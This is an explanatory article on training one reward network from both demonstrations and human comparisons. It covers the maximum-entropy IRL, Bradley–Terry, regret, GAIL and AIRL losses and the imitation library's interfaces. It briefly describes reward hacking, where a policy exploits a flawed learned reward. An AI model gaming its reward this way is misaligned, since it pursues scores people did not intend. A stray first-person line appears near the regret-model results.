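# Reward networks shared between inverse reinforcement learning and preference learning

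## What is a reward network, and why keep it separate from the algorithm that trains it?

A reward network is a neural network that takes a step or a stretch of an agent's behaviour and outputs a number, which a learning algorithm uses as the agent's reward. For language models, it is usually called a reward model. Engineers train one when they can't easily write a formula for what they want the agent to do. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward from demonstrations (recordings of an expert doing the task). Preference learning fits the reward to comparisons (judgments about which of two pieces of behaviour is better). Both methods produce a function from behaviour to a number, so in principle a single network can serve both.

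### The basic terms

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) simulated a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a table. The simulated person wants the arm to stay close to the table in one version and to avoid passing over a laptop in another.

The *state* is the situation at one moment, here the positions of the arm's joints and of the objects on the table. An *action* is what the robot does in one time step, such as setting its joint velocities. The *dynamics* describe how a state and an action lead to the next state. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) writes them as a probability distribution over next states that depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* is the rule or network the agent uses to choose actions, often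 written π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s.

The *reward* is a number for each step, and the *return* is the total over time:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a spill 100 steps from now counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Reinforcement learning searches, mostly by trial and error, for a policy with a high expected return.

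A policy depends on both the dynamics of the world and the preferences of the person who wants the coffee, while the reward represents only the preferences. If somebody fits the arm with a slower motor, the best policy changes, but a spill is just as bad as before. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis make this separation in their formulation, treating the dynamics as known and the preferences as unknown.

Writing a good reward by hand is hard. If the reward is just minus the distance to the goal, a robot arm that maximises it may well carry a cup straight over a laptop at a bad angle. The traditional fix is to use a weighted sum of *features*, which are quantities the designer thinks matter. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) lists eight candidates for an arm with a coffee cup: the cup's tilt, the arm's height above the table, and its distance from the person, the laptop, an apple, a bowl, a fork and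 a marker. But the designer has to think of every feature that matters, because no choice of weights can make up for a missing one. Mehta and Losey instead used a small neural network with two hidden layers. It takes the state directly as input and outputs a score between −1 and +1, and a movement's score is the sum of the scores of its states. Designers who have good features can still add them to the input.

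### What people provide, and what it costs them

To demonstrate the cup task, a person guides the arm by hand through the whole movement, which takes time and some skill. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) point out in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that a demonstrator has to know how to do the task, while someone giving feedback only has to judge the outcome. Some behaviour is too hard for anyone to demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot with many degrees of freedom and a body very unlike a human one. But demonstrations can be a by-product of work people do anyway. For *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, who together drove for over 3,000 hours in twelve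 weeks.

To make a comparison, a person watches two short segments of behaviour and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. Christiano and colleagues showed segments lasting one to two seconds. Their contractors averaged three to five seconds per answer, and an experiment used between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. At four seconds each, a person can give 900 answers an hour. A plain choice between two segments yields at most one bit, so the ceiling is around 900 bits an hour. Ibarz and colleagues put the practical figure at a few hundred.

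Comparisons can cover behaviour that no expert would demonstrate. For example, a person can judge that spilling coffee on a table is better than spilling it on a laptop without doing either.

IRL looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are optimal or nearly optimal. Preference learning looks for a reward under which the segments people chose have higher total reward than the segments they rejected. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) treats both as the same problem of inferring a person's hidden reward function, but from different evidence.

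### The training loop

A deep reinforcement learning system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to score directly. The reward network supplies the rewards whenever a person isn't giving feedback. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on about 0.1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

Modern versions of both methods run the same loop:

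1. The current policy acts, and the software records what happens.
2. A person compares clips of this behaviour, or the algorithm sets it beside the stored demonstrations.
3. The algorithm adjusts the reward network to fit the result.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the return that the network assigns, and the loop starts again.

Adversarial IRL (AIRL) gets its reward from a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the policy's. In the cup example, the arm at first tips the cup in all directions while the expert keeps it level, so a level cup earns a higher reward. Once the policy has learned to hold the cup level, that difference disappears, and the remaining differences, perhaps a path over the laptop, drive the next updates. *Learning* and *acting* alternate quickly. In the AIRL stage of *Residual Reward Models* (2025),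 training lasts a million environment steps, and after every 1,000 of them the discriminator takes 100 gradient steps, each on 128 transitions from the expert and 128 from the policy. The expert is not involved after providing the demonstrations.

In preference learning, the person keeps comparing clips as the policy improves. Early on, both clips might show bad spills. Later, both might show tidy deliveries that differ only in how near the cup came to the laptop. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training improved performance and kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

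| Part of the loop | IRL | Preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| What the person supplies | Demonstrations, usually before training | Comparisons, usually during training |
| Use of the policy's own behaviour | A contrast to the demonstrations | Material for the person to judge |
| Ground for a higher score | The expert did it | The person chose it |
| Reward network | Any network from behaviour to a number | The same |
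| Policy training | Any suitable algorithm | The same |

IRL depends on the expert being good, since nobody checks whether the policy's behaviour is worse than the expert's. Poor demonstrations are a risk for other methods that use them too. Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations with comparisons in nine Atari games and found that the demonstrations did harm in the racing game Enduro, which they attributed to the expert's relatively poor play.

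The last step of the loop can use calculation instead of trial and error. Ziebart and colleagues had a map of the road network, so they could calculate how often a driver with a given reward would use each road. They then compared that with the taxi data and corrected the reward weights. Mehta and Losey worked out the arm's path by numerical optimisation, because trial and error is slow and could be unsafe with a person standing next to the robot.

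### A short history

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined the IRL problem as extracting a reward function from optimal behaviour. In 2004 Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to learning a task from an expert. Their typical case was driving, because drivers trade off many aims and would find it hard to say how much weight each one gets. Many rewards can explain the same demonstrations, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal. The maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues (2008) handled this ambiguity by considering all the distributions over routes that match the drivers' average features and choosing the one that assumes nothing beyond that match. Under that distribution, a route becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises.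 In 2011 Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis recast IRL as preference elicitation, the statistical problem of working out what a decision-maker prefers and by how much.

Learning from explicit comparisons was also an established idea by then, but the closest earlier work dealt with small problems and used hand-coded features. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled it up to neural networks, Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. Ibarz and colleagues followed in 2018 with a reward network that could train on demonstrations as well as comparisons. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) released *imitation*, a library that includes three IRL algorithms and the 2017 preference method. Its documentation page, *Reward Networks*, describes a single reward-network interface for both families.

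### Reasons for keeping the network separate

The most practical reason to learn a separate reward network, rather than train a policy to copy the expert directly, is that engineers can change one part of the system without rebuilding the rest. Christiano and colleagues used the same reward-learning method with one reinforcement learning algorithm for Atari and another for simulated robots, and wrote that any algorithm suited to the domain would work. That slightly overstates the freedom of choice, because the reward keeps changing while the policy trains on it, which led them to prefer algorithms that tolerate such changes. Ibarz and colleagues switched to deep Q-learning and had to rescale the reward network's output every 100,000 steps, because deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the size of rewards. Their rerun of the preference-only setup also gave significantly different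 scores from the original, so being able to swap algorithms in the code does not guarantee similar results.

Keeping the reward network separate also makes it easier to add a second kind of feedback. A person might guide the arm through two deliveries, notice that it still swings too near the laptop, and then compare a few clips. If the demonstrations and comparisons train one network, the policy needs no change. Ibarz and colleagues found that preference feedback seriously hurt performance in the game Private Eye, except when the algorithm also turned the demonstrations into training labels for the reward network. Most of their preference labels came from a program that used the true game score, so the result is better evidence about the algorithm than about human annotators.

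A learned reward might also produce a better agent. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell, who call the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A policy learned for one robot arm is of little use to an arm with different joints, but a reward for keeping cups level might carry over. The evidence suggests that this advantage appears only when conditions change. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), AIRL did about as well as GAIL, which recovers no reward function, when the agent only had to imitate the expert under the original conditions. AIRL did much better on tasks that required transfer.

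Finally, people can examine a reward before an agent acts on it. Ziebart and colleagues converted their learned weights into seconds of driving time and found, for example, a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for each road segment, which counts against routes made up of many short roads. A neural network's weights can't be read this way, but people can feed the network a series of states, with the cup at steeper and steeper angles, and see whether the score falls. Mehta and Losey trained an ensemble of three networks on the same data and treated disagreement about which of two movements is better as a sign that the robot should ask the person. These checks matter because a separate reward adds another possible source of error. A policy trained hard on a flawed network may find behaviour that scores highly but that nobody wanted, which is known as reward hacking.

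### Three things called reuse

Researchers speak of reusing a reward network in at least three senses, and success in one is weak evidence for the others.

The mildest form of sharing is to reuse the architecture. An engineer defines a network that takes in the arm's state and outputs a number, then trains one copy on demonstrations and another on comparisons. This saves some programming, but neither copy uses what the other has learned. The library by Gleave and colleagues supports this as a standard feature.

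The trained weights can also be reused, so that what the network learned from one kind of feedback becomes the starting point for the next. A network that has learned from a few demonstrations that cups should stay level would then need comparisons only for subtler matters, such as how far to stay from the person. *Residual Reward Models*, a recent example, freezes the reward that AIRL learned from demonstrations and uses it as a prior for preference learning. This could save human effort, but mistakes from the first round of training may carry over into the second.

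In the third sense, an engineer freezes the trained reward network and gives it to a new agent, which learns from scratch with the network's scores as its only guide. The policy that trained alongside the network is called the *sampler*, and the new agent is the *relearner*. This is the most demanding use of the network because the sampler's behaviour supplied much of the training data, so the scores may be reliable only for the kinds of movement that the sampler made. A relearner with a faster arm can try movements that appear nowhere in that data, and the network will still score them.

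## How can the same network learn from demonstrations and from comparisons?

Preference learning and IRL both train a reward network through many small changes to its weights, calculated in almost the same way, that raise its score for some behaviour and lower it for other behaviour. Preference learning raises the score for the segment the person chose and lowers it for the one they rejected. IRL raises the score for what the expert did and lowers it for what an agent would do under the current reward. Both methods only require that the network output a number and that software can calculate how that number depends on each weight.

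Let r(s, a) be the network's output for action a in state s, and let R be the sum of these outputs over a segment or a whole run of the task. The gradient ∇R gives the rate at which R changes with each weight, so moving the weights a small step along ∇R raises the network's score for that segment or run.

### The loss for comparisons

Comparisons don't give the reward of any single step, so the algorithm needs a rule that turns rewards into predicted choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of choosing a segment grow exponentially with its lead in total reward:

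P(A ≻ B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

A ≻ B means that the person prefers A. The probability of this is 0.5 when the totals are equal, 0.73 when A's total is 1 higher, and 0.95 when it is 3 higher. Chess ratings are similar, in that the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how often the stronger one wins.

Training looks for the weights that make the recorded answers as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss:

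loss = −Σ [ μ log P(A ≻ B) + (1 − μ) log P(B ≻ A) ]

The sum runs over all the comparisons. The label μ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B, and ½ if they called the segments equal.

Suppose the person chose B. The log of the predicted probability is R(B) − log(exp R(A) + exp R(B)), and differentiating it gives

∇ log P(B ≻ A) = ∇R(B) − [ P(A ≻ B) ∇R(A) + P(B ≻ A) ∇R(B) ]

= (1 − P(B ≻ A)) × (∇R(B) − ∇R(A))

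The first factor is the probability that the network gave to the wrong answer, so the weights change less the better the network predicted the person's choice, with the change close to zero when the prediction was nearly certain and correct. The second factor raises B's total and lowers A's. If the person calls the segments equal, the update moves the two totals closer together.

Since R is a sum over steps, the update affects the score of every step in the clip. If a clip ends in a spill, the harmless steps before it lose some of their score too. They recover only because similar steps also appear in clips that people choose, which is one reason the method needs hundreds of comparisons.

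Suppose the reward for the coffee-carrying arm is a weighted sum w · φ of two features, progress towards the goal and number of spills. In segment A the arm makes 3 units of progress and spills once, so φ = (3, 1). In segment B it makes 2 units of progress and spills nothing, so φ = (2, 0). The weights start at w = (1, −1), so one unit of progress offsets one spill. Both segments score 2, so the model predicts each choice with probability 0.5.

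The person prefers B. For a weighted sum, ∇R is the segment's features, so the gradient is 0.5 × ((2, 0) − (3, 1)) = (−0.5, −0.5). One step of size 1 gives w = (0.5, −1.5). B then scores 1 and A scores 0, and the predicted probability of choosing B rises to 0.73.

The step also halved the weight on progress, because B happened to have less of it. The person may not object to progress, but a single answer can't show which difference mattered. If the person then prefers (3, 0) to (2, 0), another step of size 1 brings the weight on progress back up to about 0.88 and doesn't change the weight on spills.

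### The loss for demonstrations

A demonstration comes without a rejected alternative, so IRL has to get its contrast from somewhere else. The maximum-entropy method compares the demonstration with every other run the expert could have produced. If the dynamics involve no chance, the probability of a run τ is

p(τ) = exp R(τ) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp R over every possible run. The log-probability of a demonstration is R(τ) − log Z. Differentiating log Z gives the average of ∇R over all runs, with each run weighted by its probability under the current reward. Averaged over the demonstrations, the gradient is therefore

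E_expert[∇R] − E_model[∇R]

where E stands for an average and "model" means the behaviour that the current reward predicts. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives the same expression, with discounting, for worlds in which chance plays a part.

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is the expert's average features minus the model's, and learning stops when the two match, which is the condition Ziebart and colleagues started from. This argument does not apply to a neural network, which has no fixed list of features to match. The gradient still makes the demonstrations more probable, and according to the *Primer* the method appears to work well in practice.

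In the coffee example, let B be the expert's average and A the policy's. The IRL gradient is (2, 0) − (3, 1) = (−1, −1), which has the same direction as the comparison gradient and is twice as large.

| | Weights (progress, spills) | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, −1) | 2 | 2 |
| After one comparison step | (0.5, −1.5) | 0 | 1 |
| After one IRL step | (0, −2) | −2 | 0 |

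The factor of two arises because the two methods subtract different averages. IRL subtracts the policy's average, which is all A. The comparison gradient subtracts the average of the two options being compared, weighted by their predicted probabilities. At the start that average is half A and half B, so the comparison step is half as long.

After the IRL step, the reward for progress is zero, so an agent trained on this reward gains nothing by moving. If it stands still, its average becomes (0, 0), the next gradient is (2, 0), and the weights become (2, −2). Using the new policy's average corrects the overshoot. An algorithm that kept using the old policy's average would repeat the step (−1, −1) indefinitely and would soon penalise progress.

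The simple formula for p(τ) can make very wrong predictions when the dynamics involve chance. In an example from the *Primer*, an agent can take a long safe path to a reward of 1, or a shortcut that leads to the same reward half the time and to −100 the other half. The formula treats the lucky outcome as one the agent can choose for a small fixed penalty of log 2. If the discount factor is low enough, it predicts that the agent will take the shortcut, although the safe path always has the higher expected return. The causal version avoids this error by averaging over outcomes before comparing actions.

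### Adversarial training: GAIL and AIRL

To calculate the E_model[∇R] term of the IRL gradient exactly, the algorithm would have to solve the task again after every change to the reward. Guided cost learning, which the *Primer* describes, instead keeps a single policy and gives it a few steps of reinforcement learning after each reward update. It corrects for the policy's imperfections by giving more weight to runs that score well under the current reward but that the policy produces too rarely.

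*A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) showed that a sample-based version of maximum-entropy IRL is mathematically equivalent to a kind of generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a discriminator learns to distinguish real data from another network's samples. In IRL, the demonstrations are the real data and the policy produces the samples.

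The best-known method of this type is GAIL, which Ho and Ermon introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) to learn a policy from demonstrations without first recovering a reward. Its discriminator D(s, a) classifies individual steps as the policy's or the expert's, and the policy is trained to produce steps that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) defines D as the probability that a step came from the policy. The formulas below follow the AIRL convention, in which D is the probability that the step came from the expert.

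If p_E(s, a) is how often the expert produces a step and p_π(s, a) is how often the policy does, the best possible discriminator is

D(s, a) = p_E(s, a) / (p_E(s, a) + p_π(s, a))

Suppose that in a certain state the expert keeps the cup level 90% of the time and tips it 10% of the time, while an early policy does each half the time. If both visit the state equally often, D is 0.64 for the level cup and 0.17 for the tipped one, which gives the policy a signal to keep the cup level more often. Once the policy matches the expert, the two frequencies are equal, so D is 0.5 for both actions in this state and likewise in every other state.

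At that point GAIL has succeeded, but its discriminator is useless as a reward because a new agent would get the same score whatever it did. Stopping earlier doesn't solve the problem, because the discriminator then depends on the mistakes of one half-trained policy, and another agent may make different ones.

AIRL changes the form of the discriminator so that something useful remains. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses

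D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

where f is the reward network and π(a | s) is the policy's own probability of taking that action, which the software fills in. The logit of D, meaning the log of the odds that the step is the expert's, is

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

The policy uses this logit as its reward. The term −log π rewards varied behaviour, as the maximum-entropy model requires. When the policy matches the expert, D is still 0.5 everywhere, but exp f must now equal the expert's action probabilities. In the example, f is log 0.9 = −0.11 for the level cup and log 0.1 = −2.30 for the tipped one, so the network f still ranks the actions even though the discriminator's output is the same for both.

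The AIRL discriminator trains on a cross-entropy loss, like the comparison network, and its gradient has a familiar form:

E_expert[(1 − D) ∇f] − E_policy[D ∇f]

As with comparisons, each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to the probability that the classifier assigned to the wrong label. When D is near 0.5, the gradient is about half the IRL gradient. An appendix to the AIRL paper proves that AIRL matches maximum-entropy IRL when the policy is already optimal for the current reward, which is only roughly true during training. So both methods can train the network by logistic regression, with the logit R(A) − R(B) for comparisons and f − log π for AIRL.

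AIRL classifies single steps, which matters in practice. The theoretical version from 2016 classified whole runs, and it scored 461 when the AIRL researchers tried it on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. AIRL scored 1,239 and the expert 1,538. The researchers found that a discriminator trained on whole runs overfits easily and gives the policy a poor signal.

### A demonstration as a choice among everything

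The two losses look alike because both describe a person choosing. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, made this into a general recipe for learning from human behaviour. An engineer specifies the set of options the person had, and a *grounding function* that translates each option into robot behaviour. The model then assumes that the person chose approximately the best option:

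P(choice c) = exp(β R(c)) / Σ exp(β R(c′))

The sum runs over all the options c′, and R(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c stands for. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows it becomes certain that no other option was better than the one they chose.

Demonstrations and comparisons can both be modeled as choices among options, where the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βR) and R is the reward the network assigns to it. If the options are two segments, this is the Bradley–Terry model. If they are all possible runs, it is the maximum-entropy model of a demonstration. In both cases, the gradient of the log-likelihood is β times the difference between ∇R for the chosen option and the average of ∇R over all options, weighted by predicted probability.

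The recipe also covers behaviour that doesn't look like feedback. Jeon and colleagues treat hitting the off switch as a choice between a run in which the robot stops where it is and one in which it finishes what it was doing. They treat a push on the robot's arm as a choice among all the pushes the person could have given, each of which would have changed the arm's path differently.

A demonstration usually rules out more rewards than a comparison does, because the person has implicitly rejected many more alternatives. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid that has a rug and a goal. A comparison between two routes that both reach the goal can show that the person dislikes walking on the rug, but not whether they want to reach the goal. A demonstration of a good route also rules out rewards that make the goal bad, since the person could have gone elsewhere.

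But nobody observes the options a demonstrator chose from, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about them can make the inferred reward worse. Suppose a person guiding the coffee arm can't reach far enough to lift it over a shelf. An algorithm that counts the route over the shelf as an option will infer from its absence that the person dislikes it. In a comparison, the options are two clips that the person saw, so this mistake can't arise.

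To train one network on both kinds of data, an engineer can add the two log-likelihoods and follow the gradient of the sum. The engineer then needs the right β for each kind. With comparisons alone, β hardly matters, because doubling all the rewards has the same effect on the predictions as doubling β. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) points out that the rewards can no longer be rescaled freely when the same network is also trained on another loss. Someone who judges clips carefully but has shaky hands needs a high β for comparisons and a low one for demonstrations. If the engineer sets both to 1, the size of the learned rewards will be a compromise between the two datasets, probably closer to what fits the larger one.

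### Where the two methods differ

Fitting comparisons is ordinary supervised learning. Both segments in each comparison are already in the dataset, so the network can train on them without a simulator or a policy. IRL has to estimate how an agent would behave under the current reward, and that behaviour changes whenever the network changes. If the policy is slow to improve, the estimate is wrong, and high-scoring behaviour that the policy hasn't found yet keeps its high score. AIRL also requires software that can calculate π(a | s), the probability of each action, as well as sample actions from the policy.

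The methods also make different assumptions about people. IRL needs a skilled expert, while the comparison loss assumes that a person's error rate follows a particular curve. Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, someone choosing between segments whose total rewards differ by 10 makes a mistake about once in 22,000 answers. Real people make mistakes more often than that, and each one would change the weights a lot. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted chance of a mistake then never falls below 5%, so a very surprising answer barely changes the weights.

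They also summed the rewards in a clip without discounting, in effect assuming that people don't care when in the clip something happens. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) accept the Bradley–Terry model as a widely used approximation, but note that preference methods may do poorly when people's answers don't fit it.

### The regret model

The most criticized assumption is that people compare the rewards inside the two clips. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car avoids a crash and only scrapes the wall. Only the scrape lowers the reward within its clip, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will prefer the first clip, though most would surely prefer the second.

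Their alternative is that people judge how far a segment falls short of optimal behaviour. Let V*(s) be the best expected return from state s, and let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a and then acting optimally. The *optimal advantage* is A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. The *regret* of a segment is the sum of −A* over its steps, and the probability of a choice depends on the difference in regret:

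P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(A) − regret(B)))

If the dynamics are deterministic, a clip's regret equals V*(start) − (R + V*(end)). It depends on both R, the reward in the clip, and whether the clip leaves the agent better or worse placed.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal 5 steps away. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The first clip ends 3 steps from the goal and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends 7 steps away and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

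*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) states that the two models agree when both segments start in the same state, both run to the end of the task, and the task involves no randomness. Short clips cut from the middle of different runs, like those in the 2017 experiments, usually meet neither of the first two conditions.

A theoretical argument also favors regret. Suppose an agent can play safe for a reward of 0, or gamble with an even chance of winning some prize or getting −10. Gambling is worthwhile if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A person who judges outcomes and never makes a mistake will rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing in both cases, so their answers can't show whether the agent should gamble. A person who judges decisions will prefer the gambling clips, win or lose, to the safe clip when the prize is 11, and the safe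 clip to the gambling clips when it is 9. The argument weakens if people make Bradley–Terry errors, because their error rates then provide information about how much the rewards differ.

Knox and colleagues tested the models on 1,812 preferences they collected from 50 people about a delivery van in a 10 × 10 grid. The reward was +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and slightly negative for each move. The regret model predicted people's answers with a cross-entropy loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving the person's actual answer a typical probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, so the regret model did better, but neither model predicted people well. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With batches of roughly 18 to 90, the regret model did so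 more often.

I would expect these conditions to favour regret somewhat.

 

The researchers first taught everyone the task's rewards and dynamics and removed people who failed a comprehension test. *SP3O* (2026) objects that the regret model assumes people understand all of the environment's dynamics. It proposes a preference model between the two models, using a version of the Q function. Someone who has never driven the van, or who doesn't know how the coffee arm moves, can still see a spill but may not recognise a wasted step.

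Using regret also makes learning from comparisons much less convenient. To calculate the regret of a clip under a candidate reward, the algorithm has to find the best return available under that reward, which is the same planning problem that makes IRL computationally demanding. Knox and colleagues got around this for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They worked out in advance which features a set of policies would collect from each state, which let them quickly estimate the best return for any new set of weights.

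### What the network learns under the wrong model

Most preference-learning code models people's choices using summed reward. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) asked what happens if people judge by regret instead. In both cases, the probability of a choice depends on the difference between two sums over steps, but the models sum different quantities. The code fits whatever quantity explains the answers, so the network learns the optimal advantage A*, and the engineer uses it as a reward. In the task with the goal 5 steps away, the true reward is −1 for every step, but the network would learn 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away.

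Using A* as a reward does surprisingly little harm if the network learns it exactly. The best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less, so an agent that maximises the total behaves optimally. It also learns faster, because each score already reflects the action's long-term consequences. In 100 small simulated tasks, a standard algorithm learned more efficiently from the network's estimate of A* than from the true reward. The researchers suggest that this may explain why the summed-reward model has worked so well despite describing people poorly. But training an agent on A* is unnecessary, because it could just take the highest-scoring action in each state.

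Using the estimate as a reward causes problems when it is slightly off. Adding a constant to every step's score changes no prediction about two equally long clips, so the comparisons don't determine where zero is. If a loop has a positive total, the agent will repeat it forever and never finish the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the task, even when it should carry on. In 75 of 1,080 runs, training on the estimate as a reward gave a different result from simply taking the highest-scoring action, and this rule correctly predicted the direction of the difference in 73 of the 75. Adding clips that continue past the end of the task, with zero reward, moved the scores closer to the right level but didn't fully correct them.

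IRL has a similar weakness. The *Primer* warns that many implementations implicitly give zero reward after an episode ends, while some network designs can output only positive or only negative rewards. If every step earns a positive reward and falling ends the episode, a simulated robot earns more by staying upright, so an algorithm can appear to solve the task whatever it has learned. The *Primer* recommends comparing algorithms on fixed-length episodes.

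Adding demonstrations wouldn't turn A* back into the true reward. In a deterministic environment, A* is the true reward plus the change in V* from one state to the next. This is potential shaping, which the *Primer* proves leaves the maximum-entropy policy unchanged. The demonstrations are therefore as probable under A* as under the true reward, so the IRL loss is the same for both. AIRL's basic network also converges to an advantage, in its maximum-entropy form, which is why the full method splits f into a reward term and a shaping term. A network trained on both kinds of feedback could fit all its data and still have learned which movements are good for one arm, rather than what the person wants from any arm.

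## What must a shared reward network provide in code?

Both losses need only a number and its gradient, so a programmer can write the reward network once and pass it to either kind of algorithm. In *imitation*, the open-source Python library by Gleave and colleagues, AIRL, GAIL and the 2017 preference method all accept the same network object. But each treats the network's output differently, which matters when moving a network from one to another.

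### One transition in, one number out

A reward network in *imitation* must implement one method, `forward(state, action, next_state, done)`. Each argument is a batch of transitions, and the method returns one reward per transition. For the coffee arm, `state` might hold the joint angles and the cup's position, `action` the joint velocities, and `next_state` the same values as `state` one time step later. The `done` flag is true if the episode ended on that step.

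The standard network, `BasicRewardNet`, joins its inputs into one vector and passes it through fully connected layers. Four switches determine which inputs it uses. By default, `use_state` and `use_action` are on, while `use_next_state` and `use_done` are off. A version for images has the same switches but needs at least one of `use_state` and `use_next_state` to be on, because a convolutional network needs an image as input.

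The switches limit what the reward can express. With the defaults, the network can penalise a fast movement while the cup is full, but its input doesn't include the resulting spill until the next step. If the spill ends the episode, the input never includes it. Turning on `use_next_state` fixes this. The network has no memory under any combination of switches, so a rule such as "don't pass over the laptop twice" only works if the state records the first pass.

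### Two ways of calling the network

According to the documentation for *imitation*, a reward network has to work in two modes. When an algorithm fits the network, it calls `forward`, which tracks gradients. When an algorithm trains a policy, it calls `predict_processed`, which returns numbers without gradients. `predict_processed` can also apply post-processing that helps the policy but would interfere with fitting the network. A basic network has no post-processing, so both methods return the same numbers.

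A wrapper around the simulator replaces the environment's reward with the network's at every step, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can train as it would in an ordinary environment, without calling the network directly. The wrapper in *imitation* also records the original reward separately, so researchers can measure true performance while the agent trains on the learned reward.

Algorithms that learn from stored transitions also need a way to recompute rewards, because the stored rewards go out of date whenever the network changes. *imitation*'s *Developer Guide* describes a wrapper for the store that returns each transition with a reward from a chosen reward function.

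### The same network in three algorithms

The preference code, *imitation*'s *Learning reward models using preference comparisons*, uses the network's output directly. It calls `forward` on every transition in two clips, sums the differences in reward between them, and converts the total into a predicted choice with the Bradley–Terry formula. It limits the total to ±50 to avoid numerical overflow. The code then adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, and the policy trains on `predict_processed`.

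Some of the defaults differ from the 2017 experiments. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, but the code's default is 0%. Clips are 100 steps long. The code computes synthetic preferences from the environment's true reward, which its comments described as "currently the only option" as of April 2024, so anyone who wants human answers has to write the code to collect them.

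The program computes synthetic answers from the rewards recorded in the clips, so the code puts its recorder between the simulator and the wrapper that replaces the reward. The clips then contain the true rewards. If the order were reversed, the program would compute its answers from the learned reward, and the network would train on its own output.

The code also trains the reward network before the agent starts learning from it. It collects 10% of the comparisons from the untrained agent and trains the network on them for 200 times as many passes as usual. Otherwise, the agent could learn a bad policy from a random reward and be unable to unlearn it.

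For AIRL, the network's output is the f in the discriminator formula. The code in *imitation*'s *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)* calls `forward` and subtracts log π(a | s) from the output to get the logit. It raises an error if the policy can't supply action probabilities. Each training batch contains equal numbers of policy and expert transitions.

In *imitation*, the policy receives the network's processed output without the −log π term, whereas in the AIRL paper its reward was the whole logit, which includes that term. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its actions are, so the reinforcement learning algorithm has to provide the entropy bonus through its own entropy setting. If a user leaves that setting at zero, training no longer matches the maximum-entropy derivation.

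GAIL treats the network's output L as the logit itself, with no correction for the policy's probabilities. The GAIL code in *imitation* then converts it into a reward for the policy:

reward = −log(1 − D) = log(1 + exp L)

In the earlier cup example, D was 0.64 for the level cup and 0.17 for the tipped one. The policy's rewards are therefore about 1.03 and 0.18. The conversion keeps any two steps in the same order but changes the gap between their scores. Raising L from 4 to 5 adds 0.99 to the reward, while raising it from −5 to −4 adds only 0.01.

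| Algorithm | What the loss uses | What the policy receives |
|---|---|---|
| Preference comparisons | Outputs summed over each clip | Output after post-processing |
| AIRL | Output minus the log-probability of the action | Output after post-processing |
| GAIL | Output, read as a logit | log(1 + exp output) |

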